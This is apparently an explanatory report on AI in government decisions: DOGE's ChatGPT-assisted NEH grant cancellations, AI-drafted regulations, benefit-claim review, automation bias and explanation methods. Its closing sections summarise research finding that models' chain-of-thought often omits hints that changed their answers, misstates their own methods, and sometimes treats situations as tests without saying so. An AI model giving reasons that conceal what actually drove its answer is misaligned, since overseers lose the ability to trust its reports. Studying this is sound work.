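On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by withdrawing money from private scholars and writers because of the viewpoint it saw in their work. It had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, sex, religion and similar traits to choose which grants to cancel. And DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants, because Congress gave authority over that money to the agency's chair.

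In its brief, the government described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step" that Fox used to bring out the context of each grant. McMahon understood this as an argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint, and she compared it to a television comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." SDNY Blog, which covers the court, quotes her reasons for rejecting the argument: DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the resulting rationales made sense. Because ChatGPT was the government's chosen instrument, its classifications were attributable to the government.

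This reasoning holds even if nobody knows why the model answered as it did, because the prompt stated the unlawful criterion in plain English and a judge could read it. If Fox had instead asked ChatGPT to rate each project's scholarly merit from 1 to 10, and the model had given lower scores to work on Black history, the grantees would have had much more trouble proving that the government had acted against a viewpoint, even though DOGE would still have chosen the tool and adopted its answers. They would have needed to compare hundreds of scores, and perhaps to run the model themselves on altered descriptions.

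The ruling is narrower than some commentary suggests. DOGE lacked the legal power to cancel the grants, so the grantees would have won on that ground even if Fox had carefully read every application. McMahon declined to rule on the claim that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. The quality of ChatGPT's explanations would have mattered most to that claim. The ruling therefore makes officials answerable for how they use a model's output, but it doesn't settle how good the output must be.

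McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeals court is considering the equal-protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* notes that the scholarly associations are pursuing a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

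The use of ChatGPT became known only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the cancellations, and none of them showed how anyone had selected the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheets. Ascher points out that courts rarely see discriminatory reasons written out as openly as in these spreadsheets. ChatGPT left a sentence for each grant, while a person skimming 1,162 descriptions might have left only a column of ticks. This written record is an advantage of using a language model, but it came too late to help grantees challenge the decision in April 2025.

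### Drafting and repealing regulations

A federal regulation can bind millions of people and can take months or years to make. The agency publishes a proposed text with a preamble explaining it, invites public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule.

The Department of Transportation, which writes safety rules for aircraft, pipelines and freight trains, wants to use Gemini, Google's language model, for much of that work. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026 from internal records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing of regulations. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, according to meeting notes. He told colleagues that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea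 to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

The 80% to 90% figure is one attendee's memory of a presenter's estimate, and the demonstration did little to support it. The presenter took a topic from the audience, typed keywords and got back something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part with legal force. The presenter reportedly described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", though agencies use preambles to explain why they chose one rule over another, and the public and the courts can test that explanation.

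The officials' better argument is that delay harms people, because a safety rule that arrives two years late leaves them exposed to the hazard for those two years. The department also has fewer people to do the work. Its workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000 since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, according to federal data cited by ProPublica. Even critics of the administration take this argument seriously. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) expects the next administration to face even more work with fewer people. He thinks models can already help by reviewing research, challenging weak points in a proposal and improving the prose.

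But the same departures also weaken the plan, as Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told ProPublica, because the subject experts who left could have caught a model's mistakes. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Comparisons like this go out of date quickly as models improve, and Ascher admits that his own account of their weaknesses may too. Even with a better model, though, the department would still need someone who understands a draft well enough to answer for it.

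DOGE made the most ambitious proposal for repealing regulations. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation that called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. DOGE's program would write the necessary documents, and attorneys would edit them. According to Ascher, the Treasury Department has since reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents. Other agencies are developing tools to sort public comments.

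It is uncertain how far agencies have gone beyond plans and tools. By January 2026 the Transportation Department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it. Neither ProPublica nor Ascher names a final regulation that a model drafted or a repeal that a model selected. Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear", but two of the administration's technology officials doubted the claim, and one attributed it to marketing.

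A tool for choosing rules to repeal would need a criterion, and a prompt can obscure that criterion, as it did at NEH. Suppose an official asks a model to list the department's unnecessary safety rules, one of which requires a second brake inspection on certain freight trains. The second inspection hardly ever finds a fault, but a fault it does find could derail a train, so the rule could be classed as either unnecessary or necessary. The model's answer depends on how it weighs cost against rare disasters, which is a central question of safety policy. The official receives a list of 300 rules with a plausible sentence beside each, and she may not notice that the word "unnecessary" in her prompt left that question open.

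Unlike the grantees, members of the public would have a chance to object, because an agency must normally invite comments before it repeals a rule. They could defend the second inspection on its merits. But unless the agency published the prompt, they could not challenge the criterion that put this rule on the list and left others off. A small organisation would also struggle to answer 300 proposals at once.

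### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Ascher proposes that agencies should not use a language model where checking its answer would take about as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch, or more. For example, a lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a proposed rule is consistent with one court decision by reading that decision, but to check that the rule is consistent with all relevant decisions, she would have to find and read them herself.

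The NEH descriptions show how strict this test is. Reading a paragraph and deciding whether the project relates to DEI takes perhaps two minutes, so one person could have read all 1,162 in about 39 hours. Checking ChatGPT's answers would have taken just as long, since the checker has to read the same paragraphs. By Ascher's test, the model should not have been used, and it saved time only because nobody checked its answers. If the question had been whether a project actually advanced a DEI programme, a checker would have needed to read the full application, which would have taken even longer.

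One objection is that an agency doesn't have to check every answer, because people could review a random sample of 100 and accept the rest if the sample passed. Ascher allows for something similar with public comments, since a single rule can draw thousands. An agency might run a model on the comments from an old rulemaking and compare its summary with the one staff wrote at the time. He isn't sure this would be enough, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to answer a significant comment.

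Checking a sample of a model's answers works best where a few errors do little harm. If a model lists candidates for repeal and experts then study each one, the remaining errors are mostly rules the model failed to list, which stay in force. When a model reviews public comments, overlooking something is the dangerous kind of error, and finding what was missed requires reading all the comments. When a model reviews grants, a sample could show that 95% of its answers were right, but a scholar among the other 5% would still need someone to look at her case.

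Ascher's other suggestions deal with the prompt. Officials should avoid questions that suggest the answer they want, ask the model for objections and uncertainties, and ask important questions more than once, since the answer can vary. Anyone who reviews an output should also see the prompt that produced it, which takes almost no effort. McDonald saw the rationales on Fox's spreadsheet without knowing that ChatGPT had written them, so he could tell that some were wrong but not that they all came from one question about whether a project related "at all" to DEI.

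Ascher also wants agencies to base the amount of text they generate on how much their staff can review. If one of the Transportation Department's 20-minute drafts contained 200 claims about law, engineering or cost, and a specialist needed 15 minutes to check each one, the review would take 50 hours. That may still be far quicker than writing the rule by hand, but ten such drafts would need 500 hours from specialists, and the department has been losing the people who could do that work.

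## Why human review often fails to put a person in charge

Most public bodies that use an automated system have an official review the result before it takes effect. Michael McDonald saw that some of the reasons on the NEH spreadsheet were wrong and objected, but DOGE went ahead anyway. Reviewers are probably seldom overruled this openly. More often, they can reject a result but rarely do, because of how their jobs are arranged.

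### From advice to decision

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to score every claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that the payment is wrong. Each day the office sends the 400 highest-scoring claims to a reviewer, who can clear each claim or suspend it under her own name.

The model's scores determine which claims the reviewer sees. If a badly wrong claim gets a low score, she will never open the file, so she can't correct the mistake. The files she does open are already marked as suspicious.

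The score also gives the reviewer a starting point. When the screen shows 87 and recommends suspension, she considers whether to depart from that score instead of what to make of the claim. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other factors.

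If the screen also showed the reviewer that the claimant's declared rent was higher than the landlord's figure, she could compare the two. With only a score of 87, she must either trust it or work through the claim from the beginning.

Disagreeing with the system is also riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. If she wrongly suspends a claim with a fraud score of 87, she has followed the system like everyone else. If she clears it and the claimant was cheating, the record shows that she overrode a warning. Many offices require extra paperwork only when a reviewer overrides the system.

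A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. At 240 words a minute, she can read fewer than 300 words in that time. She can confirm that the file belongs to the right person, compare one payslip with the earnings on the claim, or notice that a document is missing. She can't read four months of bank statements, telephone the claimant, or find out why someone missed an appointment. The checks she can do mostly catch clerical errors and won't reveal that the model gives too much weight to a recent change of address.

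She could divide her time unevenly. If she spent ten minutes on each of 20 difficult cases, she would have 44 seconds for each of the other 380. That is sensible, but she has to pick the 20, and the quickest way is to use the score. If every override needs a written reason that takes five minutes, each override uses up the time for about four other cases.

### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

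IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims to check. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. The department says staff will make all the decisions.

The check is called a Targeted Case Review. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice organisation Welfare Benefits Unit, says it can find that a claimant receives too little as well as too much. But a review is a burden even for claimants whose claims are correct, since they typically have to provide bank statements and answer questions about them. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant blames repeated reviews for destroying her life and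 says the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account doesn't establish how common such harm is or whether a model helped select her, but it makes it hard to treat selection as just a step before the real decision.

A good model could spare some people a needless review. If one claim in ten is wrong, 400 reviews chosen at random will find about 40 wrong claims and trouble about 360 people whose claims are fine. If a model chose the claims and three in ten of them were wrong, the same number of reviews would find 120 wrong claims and trouble 280 people. That is a large gain for both the taxpayer and the claimants, provided the 280 don't come mainly from one group.

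Ministers' answers to Parliament make it hard to tell how DWP has selected cases so far. In April 2024, Paul Maynard told an MP that the department used "a range of advanced analytics" to find claims for staff, including Targeted Case Review agents, to review (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2024). Asked a similar question in December 2024, after a change of government, Andrew Western denied that the department used algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these cases (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024).

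In October 2026, Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals proved justified, and how the results differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that DWP doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the figures he had requested.

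These answers can all be accurate. Analytics need not produce a risk score, and a case review isn't a fraud investigation. If a model sends a claim to a reviewer who sends it to investigators, the model has not referred it "directly". But the October answer came four weeks before news of the test, and an MP would have learned very little from it about whether software influenced who came under suspicion.

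An older DWP model, which flags risky requests for advances (loans against a claimant's first payments), gives some idea of what the department would need to measure. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 flagged requests that agents reviewed and rejected. DWP estimated fraud in advances for 2024-25 alone at between zero and £60 million. It had no formal programme of random checks to narrow that range, so nobody can say how much fraud the model missed.

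The 7,000 rejections also don't show how critically the agents reviewed the flags. If the model flagged 7,100 requests, the agents agreed with it almost every time. If it flagged 70,000, they disagreed nine times out of ten, and 63,000 people waited for a loan because of a false alarm.

MPs had earlier asked the department to share its latest fairness assessment, "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal analysis of the advances model had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom it flagged. A conscientious agent can't undo such a disparity, because although she can approve the loan of each person wrongly flagged, after a delay, she has no list of the people in other groups whom the model should have flagged.

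### Experiments on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have raised doubt. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it. Experiments have found both, and some well-designed ones have found neither.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. They got the same result with 904 participants in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third.

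This is good evidence against the idea that people find machines especially persuasive. It doesn't show that the participants weighed the advice well, because people who defer too much to both experts and algorithms would also treat the two alike.

The second experiment found a different problem, which the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. A reviewer like this would correct the system's errors for some people and not for others. The civil servants, who took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern. In that scandal, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The researchers suggest that it had made officials more alert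 to discrimination, but civil servants may also have differed from the public before the scandal.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminated. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with automated recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

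These professionals reviewed one file at a time, and a recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable. As with the housing office's refusals, the pattern shows only across many files, so the professionals may not have been careless.

Language models add a written argument to the recommendation. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose and let them consult advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the doctors given error-free advice.

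Twenty hours of training evidently did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. We can't know from the trial how much the training helped, since every participant had it. The trial also had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from the good advice given to the second group rather than the bad advice given to the first. It was also small. But the doctors had the full description of each case, which is more than many benefits reviewers have, and wrong advice still seems to have misled some of them.

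The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions made with Allegheny County's child-welfare score. Because of a technical fault, the software showed hotline staff some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), compared the scores shown with those the model should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had other information, including what the caller had reported and the family's earlier records.

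Allegheny's staff could catch errors that came from faulty inputs because they could compare the score with the family's real history. It is less clear whether they could have caught a mistake in the model's weights. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it.

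### The argument that review legitimises bad systems

Green argues more broadly against relying on human reviewers. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidelines, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely. The documents rarely cite evidence that these measures protect people. He concludes from the research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require.

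Some reviewers trust a system too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Other reviewers overrule a system and make the decision worse. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

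Even a capable reviewer can make results worse. Suppose the model is right in 360 of the day's 400 cases and wrong in 40, and the reviewer can tell a right result from a wrong one 80% of the time. She will correct 32 of the 40 errors but also overturn 72 of the 360 correct results, leaving 80 wrong decisions instead of 40. To do better than the model alone while still catching those 32 errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 32 of the correct results, or about 9%.

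Green argues that if review does so little, requiring it does harm, because it makes a poor system acceptable. Officials who would never let a faulty algorithm decide alone adopt it because a person will be watching. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and relied on their discretion to guard against its errors. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score has no use unless it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so.

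Requiring human review also shifts blame onto front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers investigated badly, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

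Much of the research tested reviewers under bad conditions, so better conditions might produce better review. Green accepts that some improvement is likely. Experiments have found, for instance, that people use advice better if they must record a preliminary decision before they see it. But he doubts that better design can solve the whole problem, because agencies adopt algorithms for tasks at which the algorithms outperform people, and then ask people to spot the algorithms' mistakes.

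That objection is strong when the reviewer and the model have the same information, but much weaker when the reviewer has information the model lacks. If the model runs on last month's data and a hospital's letter arrived this morning, a reviewer can see that a claimant missed three appointments because she was in hospital, without being the better forecaster. The Allegheny result fits this explanation. An override can also be right even if it makes predictions less accurate. A judge may release a man with a high risk score because his children have nobody else, which is a reason about what should happen rather than what he is likely to do.

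Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing and supply evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case. He and the defenders of better review therefore agree on more than his paper's title suggests. An agency would meet his objection if it ran the trial he asks for and found that its reviewers caught most errors and added few.

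### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer most needs evidence that doesn't come from the system, such as the original documents or a conversation with the claimant. She should look at it and write down a provisional view before she sees the score. Otherwise the score will influence how she reads the file.

This is slow and expensive. At 15 minutes a case, one reviewer can get through 32 cases in an eight-hour day, so 400 cases would need 12 or 13 reviewers. An office that can pay for only one could more honestly give her 32 cases to examine properly, instead of 400 to check for 72 seconds each, and acknowledge that the machine decides the other 368. Claimants would then at least know whether a person or the machine had decided their case, and the office would have to justify using the model by the model's own record.

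The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result, which Australian assessors lost for ongoing home care, and that authority must be practical to use. If overriding requires a written reason and agreeing requires only a click, she has an incentive to agree because it saves time. The office could ask for a sentence of explanation either way, which would keep the accountability that seems to reduce automation bias and apply it to agreement as well. Explaining the score to the reviewer is a less certain remedy, since people in some experiments trusted wrong advice more when it came with an explanation.

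Finally, the office should track how often reviewers override the system, although the rate is easy to misread. Suppose reviewers override 2% of results, or eight of the 400, and a separate audit finds that the model is wrong in 40. Even if all eight overrides were correct, reviewers missed 32 errors. A rate of 10% would look better, but all 40 overrides might be mistakes. And if reviewers were right to override 30% of results, Green would say, with some justification, that the office should repair or abandon the model.

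An office can test reviewers more directly by planting files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct results they overturn. Airport security managers similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. But planted files can't test how the model selects cases for review. To test that, the office would need to add a random sample of the claims the model didn't select, and hide the scores so that reviewers couldn't tell which they were.

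## What can be learned of a model's reasons

A reviewer who sees a fraud score of 87 will want to know where the number came from. Models like the housing office's 500 trees output only the score, so an office that wants an explanation usually runs a second method afterwards to produce one. Because this after-the-fact explanation is separate from the calculation that produced the score, it can be wrong about the model, and a reader can't tell this from the explanation alone.

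### Sharing out a score

SHAP, one of the most common methods, assigns part of the score to each fact in a file. It uses the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a housing model uses two facts, income and number of children, and gives an applicant 70 points out of 100. To work out how much credit each fact gets for her score, the explanation software needs the score she would have had if one or both facts were unknown. The model can't run with missing facts, so the software fills them in with values from other households and averages the resulting scores.

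| Facts known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Income only | 50 |
| Number of children only | 45 |
| Both | 70 |

The credit for fact $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ facts, $S$ is any group of facts that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the facts in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in the score when fact $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is a weight equal to the share of all possible orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

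Two facts can come in only two orders, so each order has a weight of one half. Income adds 10 points if it comes first (50 − 40) and 25 if it comes second (70 − 45), so its credit is 17.5. The number of children adds 5 points if it comes first (45 − 40) and 20 if it comes second (70 − 50), so its credit is 12.5. The credits add up to 30, the difference between her score of 70 and the starting score of 40. With 40 facts there would be more than a trillion groups, so software usually estimates the credits or uses a shortcut.

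The credits don't show the model's rule, even though they look like entries in a points table. In the four scores, her income alone adds 10 points, her children alone add 5, and the combination adds another 15. The formula splits those 15 points equally between the two facts. A model that always gave 17.5 points for an income like hers and 12.5 for a family like hers, with nothing extra for the combination, would produce the same credits. A childless applicant with the same income might get 50 points from the first model and 57.5 from the second.

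She also can't learn from the credits what would have changed the result. Suppose she needed 75 points for a flat and scored 70. She earns £18,000 and has three children, and the software compared her with one household, which earns £30,000 and has one child. In one possible model, the score for a family with three children rises steadily as income falls, from 45 at £30,000 to 70 at £18,000, and keeps rising at the same rate below that. She would have reached 75 if she had earned £2,400 less. In another possible model, the score jumps from 45 to 70 when income falls below £24,000 and is otherwise constant, so a lower income would not have helped. Both models fit the four scores in the table, and her income gets a credit of 17.5 under both.

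### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation answers her question directly by naming a change in the facts that would have changed the result. Under the first model, the office could tell her that she would have been offered a flat if her income had been £15,600. The office finds this figure by changing the income in her file and rerunning the model until the score reaches 75. The method also works on a model that nobody can read, provided the office can run it. The explanation is true of the model that scored her if the office uses the same version.

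But there are usually many true counterfactuals, and the office chooses which to give her. If the decision draws on 40 facts about her, one counterfactual might concern her income, another a fourth child, and another her last address. The office could pick the one that sounds most reasonable and leave out the one about her address, which might have led her to object.

Some changes are also useless as advice. Nobody should have a child to gain five points, and a family can't change where it lived three years ago. Other changes describe households that hardly exist, because the facts about a household are linked. If her income fell by £2,400, her benefits and perhaps her rent arrears would change too, and the model may also use those. The threshold would also be different the next time she applied.

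A counterfactual explanation can also hide a mistake in the file. If a clerk had recorded that an applicant had one child instead of three, the office could still tell her truthfully how much lower her income would have had to be for a different decision, and she might never learn of the error. She also needs the list of facts used in the decision. Even with both, she would not know why the facts that decided her case should matter.

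### When explanations disagree

Methods for estimating how much each fact contributed to a model's result often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

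The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 American defendants, with a label for high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more about a model that classified news articles, where they ranked individual words. For images, two methods that rated the importance of patches of a picture agreed closely, but two that rated single pixels showed almost no agreement.

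Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, as the housing example shows. A gradient method measures how steeply the score responds to a very small change in a fact. In the model with a single jump at £24,000, a small change to an income of £18,000 does not change the score, so the gradient for income is zero, although its Shapley credit is 17.5. Both numbers are correct, but an official who reads both as "the importance of income" will think one must be wrong.

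Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of explanations that disagreed, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or came from people who didn't know what to do. An agency that wanted a particular answer could therefore choose the method that gave it without doing anything unusual. Someone who builds a system can also design its explanations to hide what the model uses.

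*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that part of the trouble is unavoidable for methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The first, completeness, is that the credits add up to the gap between the score and the average for the comparison group, as 17.5 and 12.5 did. The second, linearity, is that when a score is a sum of separate contributions, each fact's credit depends only on its own contribution. For models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, nobody can rely on such credits to tell whether raising a fact's value would raise or lower the score, and in the worst case the credits are no better than a coin toss for this purpose.

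The proof uses the freedom that separated the two housing models. A flexible model can behave in any way close to the applicant's file and still produce the same credits by compensating further away, among the comparison households. A fact with a credit of zero can therefore still affect the result, although medical researchers have taken zero to mean no effect when deciding which patients a clinical trial could admit. The theorem concerns the worst case, but the credits also did poorly in tests on eight standard datasets. They are trustworthy for a simple weighted sum, which is already easy to understand without them. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, much as the office did with the applicant's income.

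*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Officials would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of facts by their influence on a model's decisions can be faithful, stable and complete when the facts are correlated. If income and council-tax band rise together, one model may rely mostly on income and another, trained the same way and equally accurate, on the tax band. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so it can't be stable. An office could avoid the contradiction by reporting the two facts as tied, which would be more honest, though less satisfying.

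### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write out reasons that look much like an official's statement of reasons. Many current models first produce a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, and then a shorter final answer. Readers naturally take the working as a record of how the model reached the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The AI company Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and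 that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not a sign that it is complete.

Both models are now well out of date. Young repeated the test on 12 newer and older models that anyone can download, using 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often.

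How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36% when it was the model's own supposed answer from an earlier conversation. This last result should worry a benefits office, because a claimant's file often contains an earlier decision. A model might follow a refusal from 2024 but give the claimant's savings as the reason, without mentioning the refusal.

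These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly double Anthropic's. The difference is probably because Young used blunter hints and a looser standard for an acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated. Even within Young's study, two ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 70% and 83%. But by the stricter count, nine of the 12 models left the hint out of their reasoning in roughly a quarter of cases or more.

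A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model released by OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The final answers may also have omitted the hint simply because the prompt asked for one option, and a short reply didn't need to discuss sources. Either way, an agency that keeps only the final answers loses most of the disclosure. Justin Fox's spreadsheet of humanities grants contained only short answers like these.

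*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, an artificial test that some researchers think exaggerates the problem. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently for each. An office could test for this by asking whether household A is in greater need than household B, and then whether B is in greater need than A. If the model answers yes both times, at least one of its arguments can't be the real basis for ranking them. Models trained to reason at length did better in the paper, though not perfectly.

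In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what written reasoning needs to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must really depend on the steps, and the text must include every important cause. They also want the steps to be sound, though less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a Claude model adding 36 and 59. Researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it combined a rough memory of what numbers near 36 and 60 add up to with a separate, more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the digits and carried the one. The answer was right and the method it described works, but the model hadn't used that method. Barez and colleagues think such gaps are likely to persist, because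 these models run many calculations at once and a written explanation can describe only one at a time.

They think the reasoning is worth keeping because it is useful for communication and for spotting trouble, but they object to treating it as sufficient by itself. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text showed how the model worked.

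### Testing the reasons

The counterfactual method also works for language models, with the prompt in place of the housing file. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents software that searches a model's replies for odd behaviour, proposes possible causes, edits the prompt and collects up to 30 new replies for each edit. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short computer program in 26 of 30 replies. The program had a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range, but the function used them differently. When the software renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 replies.

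Investigating one answer this way costs about one or two dollars, so someone could have investigated all 1,162 of ChatGPT's answers about humanities grants for roughly $1,200 to $2,300. For a book on Jewish writers, the investigator could delete the word "Jewish" from the description and ask the same question 30 more times. If the answers changed from yes to no, she would know that the word had made the difference, whatever reason ChatGPT had given.

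Editing the input wouldn't settle every case. Karvonen and colleagues mostly studied behaviour with one clear cause, and they filtered out cases where trivial rewording changed the reply for no apparent reason. An assessment that rests on a whole file rather than one decisive sentence would be harder to explain this way.

Researchers have also tested whether a model has special insight into itself. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own replies, and trained each to predict the other's replies from the same kind of data. Both improved, but neither predicted its own replies better than the other model did. Some earlier research did find an advantage, so the question is open. If the result holds up, a model's explanation of why it refused a claim is more like an outsider's informed guess than a first-hand account.

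### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to study a model's internal activity directly, instead of relying on its written reasons. This activity consists of the numbers the model calculates as it processes text. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers could trace some of the steps from a prompt to a reply. They got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, according to their publication Transformer Circuits Thread, and even in those cases they captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

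A newer approach translates the numbers that make up a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe this activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy rebuilds the numbers badly, and training adjusts both copies to do better. This training does not directly reward true descriptions. But when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing this, and other methods supported the finding.

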